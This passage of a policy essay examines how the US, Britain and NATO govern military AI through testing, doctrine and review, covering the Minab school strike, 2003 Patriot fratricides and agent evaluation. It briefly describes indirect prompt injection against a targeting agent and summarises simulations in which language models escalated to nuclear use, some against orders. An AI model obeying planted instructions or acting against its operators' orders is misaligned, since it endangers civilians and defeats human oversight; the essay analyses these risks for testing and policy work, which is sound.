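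The first exemption is easy to defend. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a missile has no civilian status to get wrong. An exemption from senior review is not an exemption from testing, either, and officials are supposed to document it before development and again before fielding. (The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.)

All three versions of the detector could run the same model, with the same miss rate in snow. The level of review depends on the human's role, not the model's reliability, which makes sense as long as the analyst really checks each box. If the analyst accepts nearly everything, the semi-autonomous munition operates much like the autonomous one, but without the senior approvals. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for an updated definition that would treat the whole kill chain, the linked steps from finding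 a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Even the camera drone might then come within the directive as part of the chain.

Outsiders can't tell how demanding the senior review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) quoted a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. After the 2023 update, a Pentagon spokesperson still would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Perhaps no programme had built anything that needed the review, or the Pentagon did not disclose the reviews.

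The 2023 edition may have made the process easier to use. Experts told Breaking Defense that its new flowchart and working group helped officials through a previously vague process without adding major new limits. Members of Congress should also know more than the public does, because a law requires a yearly report to the defence committees, through 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A later law, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires that report to cover legal reviews too.

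### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition, which leaves the January 2023 text in place. If it changes the directive, it has 30 days to notify the defence committees and explain why.

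The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires rigorous testing and evaluation, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for it. Agencies can meet both aims if they speed up deployment by cutting duplicate forms, but not if they do it by cutting weeks of testing on a range.

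Senator Ruben Gallego worried about the second possibility. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what measures would limit the risks if a revised directive compressed testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz was less concerned, telling NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Troops have every reason to want munitions that work, but that incentive did not stop the Army from buying Sergeant York guns before they had passed a realistic test.

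Horowitz wanted Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee moved in that direction in June 2026. Its version of the annual defence bill would write the existing review process into law, add criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

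People also disagree about what the current directive means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the definitions rather than replace them, and says people disagree even on the term "autonomous weapons". A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The Congressional Research Service, however, interprets "human judgment over the use of force" as not requiring a human in the loop. The directive's text supports this interpretation, because it sets out how officials can approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action.

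Liang notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, which is a problem for testers too. They can measure whether an operator stops an attack within three seconds, but they need a definition of "appropriate" for that weapon and mission before they can measure whether the operator's judgment met it.

### Britain and NATO

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it directly, and military lawyers review its new weapons. Its main rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which the MOD issued in November 2024. Under JSP 936, each of the MOD's main organisations has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how well its projects follow the ministry's ethical principles.

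The British arrangement puts a senior officer close to the projects, whereas the Pentagon relies heavily on a small central division for its expertise in responsible AI. The officer can quickly find out what a project is doing, and investigators would know whom to ask if something went wrong. But the officer works for the organisation that wants the system. Both arrangements still need tests, since even the officer would need test results to know how often the detector misses trucks in snow.

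NATO adopted its principles of responsible use in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principles are close to the American ones but list lawfulness separately. The principle on reliability also calls for testing throughout a system's life. Member states buy and approve most of the alliance's weapons, so the principles take effect mainly through national rules.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the wording on human involvement. JSP 936 requires "appropriate human oversight", while an earlier British policy aims for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states used "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at international talks on autonomous weapons. The differences matter to diplomats, but a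 targeting cell could plausibly claim to meet all of these standards whether its analyst catches 60% or 20% of the detector's errors.

### The case for process

Testers can measure the detector's error rates, but somebody else has to decide whether wrongly flagging, say, one farm lorry in 200 is lawful and acceptable near a village. Process assigns that decision to a particular official with the authority to make it and leaves a record of why the risk seemed acceptable.

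Process can also act much earlier than testing. The first senior approval comes before formal development, when there is no weapon to test. If officials object to a munition that chooses its own targets in towns, the developers can restrict it to open country or add a way to call off an attack, and changing the design at that stage costs very little. By the time an operational test reveals the same problem, the Pentagon may have signed contracts and built a factory, which makes the program much harder to stop.

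Some harms cannot be staged in a trial. Testers cannot release an autonomous munition in a crowded market to find out how many people it attacks, or arrange a realistic nuclear crisis to see whether an AI system would recommend a launch. A rule can forbid such uses outright without an estimate of the failure rate, as the Senate committee's bill would do for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

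Supporters can add that much of the testing happens only because a rule requires it. A programme office that is short of money and behind schedule has little reason of its own to pay for an opposing force that will expose its product's weaknesses. Testers can cite Directive 3000.09 when they insist on this kind of testing.

The case for governing military AI by doctrine and process is strong, and the limits of testing make it stronger. But it assumes that officials carry out the steps and know enough about the system when they approve it.

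### What GAO's auditors found

In a report of 14 October 2026, GAO assessed how well the Pentagon was carrying out its own plans. As Military Times reported, 29 of the 64 actions (45%) in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April 2026. The Responsible AI Division, which was supposed to help projects apply the principles, had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time.

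GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. KJZZ reported mixed results. Most of the officials described at least initial steps towards following the tenets, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding.

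Ten projects are too few to support firm conclusions about 300. Even if GAO had picked them at random, finding four with requirements that don't match the tenets would be consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 12% to 74% across all projects. Czyz also pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, when requirements may still change. And a project may have a good monitoring plan, kept by someone else, even if one of its officials doesn't know about monitoring.

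The larger problem is that all of these figures measure whether people followed the process, not how a system behaves. For example, one team might never mention the tenets in its requirements, yet build a vehicle detector that finds 95% of trucks in an independent test that includes snow, nets and decoys. Another team might match every requirement to a tenet and build a detector that finds only 60%. In GAO's survey, the first project would count as a failure and the second as a success. Completing all 64 of the department's actions would not immediately improve either detector.

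The figures still matter to safety. If nobody monitors the detector after fielding, its miss rate could double when the enemy changes its camouflage, and the unit might not find out until it loses people. The three "don't know" answers are therefore a warning that the department may not learn of later failures, though they don't show whether those three systems work today. Misaligned requirements can have a similar effect, since testers usually test against the requirements. If a team ignores tenets that would have led it to require good performance in snow, testers might never fly the drone in snow.

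Defenders of the process can answer that the audit found a shortage of people, not a flaw in the idea. GAO said understaffing had held back further work on responsible AI. Officials on the projects said better access to expertise would help them, and the division told GAO that the council had stopped meeting because other work, including guidance on generative AI, took priority. A test range with only three of its ten staff would also produce poor results, but few people would take that as an argument against testing. GAO evidently thinks the process is worth repairing. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommended a formal charter for the council and action on the division's staffing, and the department agreed to both.

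The reply explains much of what went wrong, but the shortage was partly a choice. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while their office was restructuring, and by 22 October the department had carried out neither recommendation. In a January speech, Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles that take months or years "unacceptable" and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". A secretary who believes this has little reason to fill the remaining seven posts. Testing can be neglected in the same way, as the cuts to DOT&E showed, but the neglect is easier to notice because a cancelled test produces no score, while an understaffed review can still be signed off.

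Money also would not fix the confusion about who does what. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the department was often unclear about who was responsible for what, and GAO is still asking Congress to make the Pentagon define which of its organisations handle which AI tasks. This weakens the claim that process assigns responsibility, at least as the Pentagon currently practises it. The senior review does better, because the directive specifies which three officials must approve a weapon.

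Even if the division were fully staffed, the Pentagon would not know how much the tenets improve the systems. Evidence on that kind of question is scarce, as Littlewood and Strigini complained, and GAO did not design its survey to collect it. The Pentagon could collect such evidence fairly cheaply. It could take detectors from projects that followed the tenets closely and from similar projects that did not, run them all on the same independent images, and compare how many trucks each missed.

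## Targeting rules and human judgment at the point of use

Once officials have approved the vehicle detector, the unit that receives it still has to decide where to fly it and what to do about each box it draws. Doctrine helps with those decisions because it sets out who must check a target, how they must check it, and who may order the attack. Ethical principles and senior reviews don't help much at this stage.

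### From a box to an attack

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) describes the six-phase American targeting cycle. The commander sets objectives, and the staff develop a list of targets and identify suitable weapons. The commander then decides what to attack and with which forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Much of this happens long before a war for fixed sites, but the process is much faster for a target such as a truck that a drone has just found.

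Most of the protection against attacking the wrong thing comes in the second phase, target development, which includes two checks. Vetting assesses whether the intelligence about a target is accurate. Validation confirms that the target serves the commander's objectives and that attacking it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement. An officer vetting the truck the detector identified would check that it is a military truck. An officer validating it would check that destroying it helps to stop the convoy and that the rules allow the attack. Many accounts use "validation" for both checks.

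Before an attack, troops also need positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object is the lawful target they think it is. A commander can set the criteria, for example by requiring a military radio signal from the spot the detector has marked. Staff also check the target against a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and mosques. The list protects only places that someone has added to it, and Lawfare has argued that failing to keep it up to date could itself violate the law of war.

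Staff next prepare a collateral-damage estimate, using the weapon's blast, the nearby buildings and the time of day to predict how many civilians the attack would harm. If the number is too high, they can choose a smaller weapon or a different hour, or refer the decision to a more senior officer. Finally, rules of engagement set out when troops may use force and against whom. A commander can tighten them with limits on place, time and target type. For the detector, these limits might confine attacks to armoured vehicles in the open country west of a river, in daylight, and at least 500 metres from any house.

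None of these steps is specific to AI. They apply equally to a tip from an informant, and a targeting cell can follow them without knowing how the detector works.

### Making a weak detector safer

Suppose again that the detector flags 90% of military vehicles and 5% of all others. Over a market town with 20 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it draws 18 correct boxes and 50 false ones, so only about a quarter of its boxes are right. Over a stretch of front line that civilians left months ago, with 20 military vehicles and ten abandoned cars, it also draws 18 correct boxes, but on average only half a false one. A commander who confines the detector to the front line therefore cuts its false boxes a hundredfold without changing the software. The false boxes that remain also do less harm, because they are around empty cars.

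Doctrine can also draw on local knowledge that no tester had. An officer who has spent six months in the valley may know that farmers drive to market on Thursdays, or that the white lorries outside the mill belong to an aid agency. Commanders can also change doctrine within hours. If troops discover at noon that the enemy is hiding trucks against walls, the commander can order analysts to search along every wall from that evening. Retraining the model takes longer, as Maven's developers found in Ukraine, and testers then have to check the new version.

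This is a strong case for doctrine, even when the detector has done badly in tests. But the commander has to know where the detector fails to restrict it sensibly, and that knowledge has to come from tests or from mistakes. Using the detector at the front line is also safe only as long as civilians stay away. And troops have to follow a rule every time, including on the first night of a war, when their superiors want results quickly.

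### Judgment or control

Directive 3000.09 uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Many states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have instead adopted "meaningful human control", a phrase introduced in 2013 by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. The United States has resisted that phrase in the UN talks in Geneva.

In a 2018 working paper for those talks, American diplomats argued that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon and situation, and that "appropriate" is flexible enough to reflect this. A person might need to approve each attack in a town, while a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may have time only to switch on the defences and watch. The diplomats also argued that control is different from judgment. An operator who controls every function of a weapon but reflexively approves each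 strike it recommends is exercising hardly any judgment.

People who prefer "meaningful human control" worry that human judgment may come too early. An officer who studies an autonomous munition, chooses a valley and releases it at dawn has exercised judgment. If refugees enter the valley at noon, the officer may have no way to call the munition back. In a 2016 briefing for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes therefore spelled out what the phrase should require. They wanted predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and users with accurate information about the weapon and where it will operate. They also wanted people to be able to intervene in time and to answer for the result.

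In practice the two sides agree on quite a lot, including limits on time and area, which the Pentagon's directive already requires. They disagree most when a force cannot keep a person informed and able to intervene. Supporters of meaningful control would then forbid the weapon, while the American wording leaves the decision to the force that wants to use it. That flexibility is useful, but it makes the American standard hard to violate. "Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", but testers could use Roff and Moyes's list to measure whether the munition behaves predictably and whether its operator finds out about the refugees in time.

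### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, puts the toll at more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

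The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report of its inquiry, so the public knows the findings mainly through officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and, on some points, to CNN. An Air Force general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, led the inquiry and submitted the report in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions that would require the Pentagon to release it.

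The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In images from December 2025, dozens of people appear to be playing in the yard (Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*). The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed the building as part of the base, and Centcom used this outdated data to create the strike coordinates, as CNN reported in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

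At least one American, an intelligence analyst, had noticed the change and recorded remarks about it in a digital tool in 2019, but nobody had connected that tool to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official source for targeting. The MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without correcting its entry, according to a second Bloomberg report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a letter to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine (2026)). GAO had warned in 2020 that the database was "unable to meet current needs", and the replacement is years late.

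The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left analysts too little time to update thousands of records. Analysts started with mobile targets and others that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites, and left many fixed sites unchecked. According to Aydogan's (2026) summary of CNN's reporting, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts that old records needed re-verification. Antena 3 reports that a senior officer had to approve a flagged target before staff could put it on the strike list. Senior commanders set the warnings aside for "expediency", two sources told CNN (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

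Another possible safeguard was a review by Centcom's civilian-harm team, whose work included mapping where civilians were and looking for less risky ways to attack. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the officials did not know whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

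Staff had entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, since staff who could see the platform's alerts did not need Maven for a warning. Perhaps commanders saw the alerts and the staff below them did not, but only the full report could settle that.

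Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said nothing showed that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users often come to expect more of such tools than the contract promises. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some inconsistencies. This suggests the check was technically possible before the war, but it doesn't show that Palantir had agreed to provide it.

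Former military officials interviewed in March for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who compile target lists for missing changes in satellite images, and said an internet search would have revealed the school. On this view, AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. The officials are probably right about where the error began, but software that takes the building's status from an old database will repeat the error unless somebody also has it check newer sources. Relying too much on Maven would also be a human failing, so the inquiry's reported findings don't really contradict the officials.

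There is no evidence that an AI system chose the school on its own. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that people kept the final decision on what to attack (The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). The strike was under human control in the limited sense that people approved the target and the missiles went where they were sent. It failed Roff and Moyes's fuller standard because whoever approved the target did not have accurate information about the place.

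### Four chances to catch the error

A test of model accuracy would almost certainly have missed the mistake, which concerned the building's use. An image-recognition model could have scored full marks on a picture of the site by finding a two-storey building. If testers had taken their ground truth from the MIDB, they would have marked "naval facility" as correct and "school" as wrong. Software that compares old and new satellite images is more promising, and testers could measure how often it detects a new fence. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally have requested that kind of analysis if they had noticed an anomaly, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

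An end-to-end trial with planted errors would have had a better chance of exposing the weakness. Testers could take a practice list of 1,000 sites and make 20 records stale, so that each describes a base where current images show a school, a clinic or flats. A real targeting staff would then prepare the list at the speed required on the opening night of a war. If the staff caught none of the 20, the formula for clean runs would put their true catch rate below about 14%, assuming independent trials. On a real list with ten stale records, that staff would miss at least eight or nine on average. The testers could also ask the staff what they thought Maven was checking for them, and correct any mistaken belief before a war.

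Such a trial could have shown commanders only that their procedures let outdated records through, not that this particular building was a school. They might still have gone ahead, since they reportedly did so even when they had alerts about individual records.

A legal review of Maven or the Tomahawk as a weapon would not have covered individual targets. Military lawyers also check those, but Just Security points out that a review based on the building's outdated classification would not have revealed the error. The collateral-damage estimate had the same weakness, because staff who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility might have expected few civilian deaths. A lawyer could have caught the mistake by asking for the date of the newest photograph, and requiring that date in every target file would take little effort.

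Of the four, target validation is the most likely to have saved the school, had it been done as written. According to Just Security, the doctrine required current data, and officers were supposed to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an inherited label. They would have seen the playground in a recent satellite image. Reuters found the school just by looking through Iranian business listings.

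The qualification "as written" matters, though, because staff had already reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. A review does little good if the reviewer only confirms that the database label is unchanged. Bloomberg also found that joint doctrine describes vetting, the separate check on the intelligence's accuracy, as an "optional process". A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". If so, the Pentagon could make vetting mandatory for opening-day targets.

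Commanders may have had time to check their targets. Checking whether a building still looks like a naval base might take an hour with an existing image. At that rate, 100 analysts could check 3,000 sites in three ten-hour days. The Pentagon needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand outdated North Korean targets, an effort it began in 2017, but that work included collecting new images and other intelligence. Commanders could also have left unchecked buildings off the first day's list, since a building can't move. Waiting would have had some military disadvantage, because the plan was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but one more day probably wouldn't have mattered much for this building.

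AI could do some of this checking. In June 2026 the Pentagon introduced an effort to use AI agents for such work, including comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for people to review. Testers could measure how useful the agents are with the same planted records, as long as they also count false alarms, because commanders in a hurry will probably ignore an agent that flags half the list.

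The ignored alerts also matter for the legal judgment. Just Security argued in March that prosecutors would struggle to prove a war crime, since nobody in the targeting chain seemed to have known that the building was a school. It thought dereliction of duty under American military law was a more realistic charge. CNN's reporting in July made the commanders' position look worse, although the alerts warned that a record was old, not that the building was a school. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

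### The Patriot crews of 2003

At Minab the missiles hit the building that people had selected, but in the two Patriot accidents of 2003 the machine misidentified what it was tracking. Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

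In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its investigation into the Tornado's loss. The investigators found that the Patriot battery's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered types from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably also failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, but the investigators concluded that these rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft the system had misclassified.

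The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about Patriot in a report published in 2005. It described Patriot as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. The Army had designed the system for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Even if it had mistaken an aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 flights, it would have produced about four false alarms against nine real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

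Testing could have done more to prevent the Patriot accidents than to prevent the Minab strike. Testers could have switched off the identification equipment on friendly aircraft, flown them towards a battery, and recorded how often the system classified them as missiles and how often the crew would have fired. Doctrine probably made the Tornado accident more likely, because it taught the crew to trust a classification they had good reason to check. A person decided to fire, but had only a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the classification, so the decision was close to the reflexive approval that American diplomats later warned about in Geneva.

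The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had performed very poorly in the Iraq war. The board was not surprised, because the system had also performed poorly in many training exercises before the war.

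## Systems that change after they are tested

The exercises before the Iraq war provided reliable warning of problems with the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, partly because the forces took the same equipment to war. The vehicle detector also stays the same unless its developers retrain it, so the model that flies in November is the one tested in May, even if the trees have lost their leaves since then. General-purpose language models, and the AI agents that companies build on them, are much harder to keep unchanged after testing.

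Suppose the targeting cell starts using an agent alongside the detector. Each morning an officer asks it to find the enemy's supply convoys. The agent reads the detector's reports and its own notes from earlier days, chooses which databases and sensors to consult, and drafts a list of vehicles for the analyst to check. The Pentagon is building similar agents. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Language models are already used in targeting. In August War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

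If the officer asks the same question twice, the agent may produce two different lists. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and their answers can vary even under settings that users expect to remove the randomness. An agent compounds the variation because it uses the result of each step as the input to the next. If producing the list takes 50 steps and the agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it gets all 50 right only about 60% of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because an early mistake, such as searching the wrong valley, can spoil everything that follows.

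The agent also chooses what to read, so testers can't fix all of its inputs in advance, as they did when they picked every photograph in the detector's test set. If the agent reads different sources in snow than in sunshine, testers can't easily tell whether the snow or the sources changed the result. An enemy could also hide an instruction such as "ignore vehicles near the mill" in a web page, and the agent might follow it. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

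The agent's memory can also change its output after the test. If the agent wrongly noted on its third day that the white lorries outside the mill carry ammunition, that note can affect every later list, even though the model and version number are the same as on the day of the test. Vendors also replace their models every few months, and the old scores are then for a product the cell no longer uses.

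### Eight assumptions about the system under test

Richard and colleagues asked what established test methods assume. They identified 240 practices in 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, counting a practice only if the document said what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed a dozen people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. They found eight assumptions, sorted them into four groups, and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight. Their examples are invented scenarios from command and control, the work of directing forces.

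Three of the assumptions concern "specifiability", meaning that testers can describe in advance what a system may do, what inputs it will receive, and which tools and other systems it will connect to. In the example, an agent that allocates units proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other, an hour before the main attack, removes the unit screening it. Testers who sort behaviour into types might file both under "reassign a unit" and test only the harmless one.

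Another three assumptions concern stability: repeated trials sample the same process, evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change, and the system's objective stays fixed. The example here is an agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of the surrounding sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with sensor observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. Those inferences were not in its memory during testing. Because nobody has changed the software, nothing prompts a new test, and the records still describe the system as unchanged.

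The seventh assumption, composability, is that tests of the parts reliably predict how the whole system will behave. A planning agent might delegate supplies, strikes and reconnaissance to three subordinate agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different timelines, so the fault appears only when the planning agent combines them. Richard and colleagues also cite a civilian experiment in which two models, attacked separately, each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time. An attacker who used them together got unsafe outputs 43% of the time.

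The last assumption is supervisability, meaning that a person can follow what the system is doing and has the time and authority to stop it. When an agent reallocates units continuously, the officer's workload depends on how fast it produces recommendations. When fighting is most intense, the officer has the least time for each one, and approval can become routine. Richard and colleagues want forces to record how often officers reject a recommendation, and why.

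The study relies on public documents, so it may miss solutions to some of these problems that already exist in secret programmes or in the informal know-how of people on test ranges. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts. The most important limitation is that they ran no experiments. They inferred the weaknesses by comparing the methods' assumptions with how agents work, which can't show how far a particular agent's performance would differ from its test score. Several of the assumptions also fail for ordinary detectors, whose test evidence goes out of date when the enemy changes its camouflage. Agents' use of memory and delegation is a bigger departure from older practice.

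### Language models in charge of imaginary countries

Variation between runs is easier to measure than most of these problems, and researchers have measured it in simulated crises. Some of the results reached the public at third hand in June 2026, when Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reported that five language models had all escalated simulated conflicts, and that some of twelve newer models had launched nuclear strikes against orders. The article draws on Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which argues for arms control and summarises other people's experiments.

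In the five-model experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models including GPT-4 act as the leaders of countries, with actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, while another model generated the consequences. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. But the news article leaves out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models acting under a supervisor's commands in a separate simulation, and found that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies.

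*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used later models and much longer crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time on each turn. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could differ. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side was told.

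Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule had pushed a lesser nuclear choice to the top of the scale. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available.

GPT-5.2's results are the most useful for testers. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have called it passive. (Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change.)

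Each model appeared only 14 times, though, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Claude never started an all-out nuclear war, which Payne interprets as a learned limit. That may be right, since Claude often stopped just short of one. But by the formula for clean runs, 14 appearances without such a war are consistent with a rate of up to about 19%, even if all 14 were independent.

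In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave up the long games so they could run far more repetitions. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers then varied the country making the decision and some of the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times by choosing from a short list of options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

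In the crisis scenarios, a model's five answers to the same prompt all matched only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Fairly consistent models can still score this low, since one that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time. More worryingly, on 24% of prompts the same model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, so an officer who asked once would not know which kind of answer to expect next time. A consistent model isn't necessarily safe, either. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

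The wording and setting of a question can also affect the answer. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They also summarise a study by Shrivastava and colleagues, in which rewording a military crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

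Other researchers have written tests that are closer to exams. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) has 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and other doctrine, and the 21 models it tested varied widely in how well they followed them. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on military decisions and found that closed models did better than freely available ones. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from doctrine and defence news. These exams are inexpensive to run, and a force could sensibly use them to reject weak models early, much as it uses stored photographs for the detector. But a model that correctly explains what a no-strike list is for may still fail to check the list at step 37 of a long task.

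### What a simulated crisis can predict

A single counterexample from a simulation can refute a sweeping claim, such as a vendor's claim that its model never recommends nuclear use. Simulations are also good for comparisons, because testers can change the deadline, the country or the model version and keep everything else the same. If a new version threatens nuclear attack twice as often as the old one on identical prompts, someone should find out why before giving it to planners.

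The share of simulated crises that end in nuclear use does not predict how often real ones would, because the scenarios were not a random sample of future wars and no officers were present to question the models' advice. The results also depend on which options the models are given. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation instead.

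It is also hard to judge whether a given rate is too high without a human baseline, which Jensen and colleagues didn't have. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. That comparison is more informative, but it concerns older models. Finally, a force adds instructions, documents and tools to a model before fielding it. Any of these may change the advice, so testers would have to repeat the scenarios on the finished system.

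### Models that recognise a test

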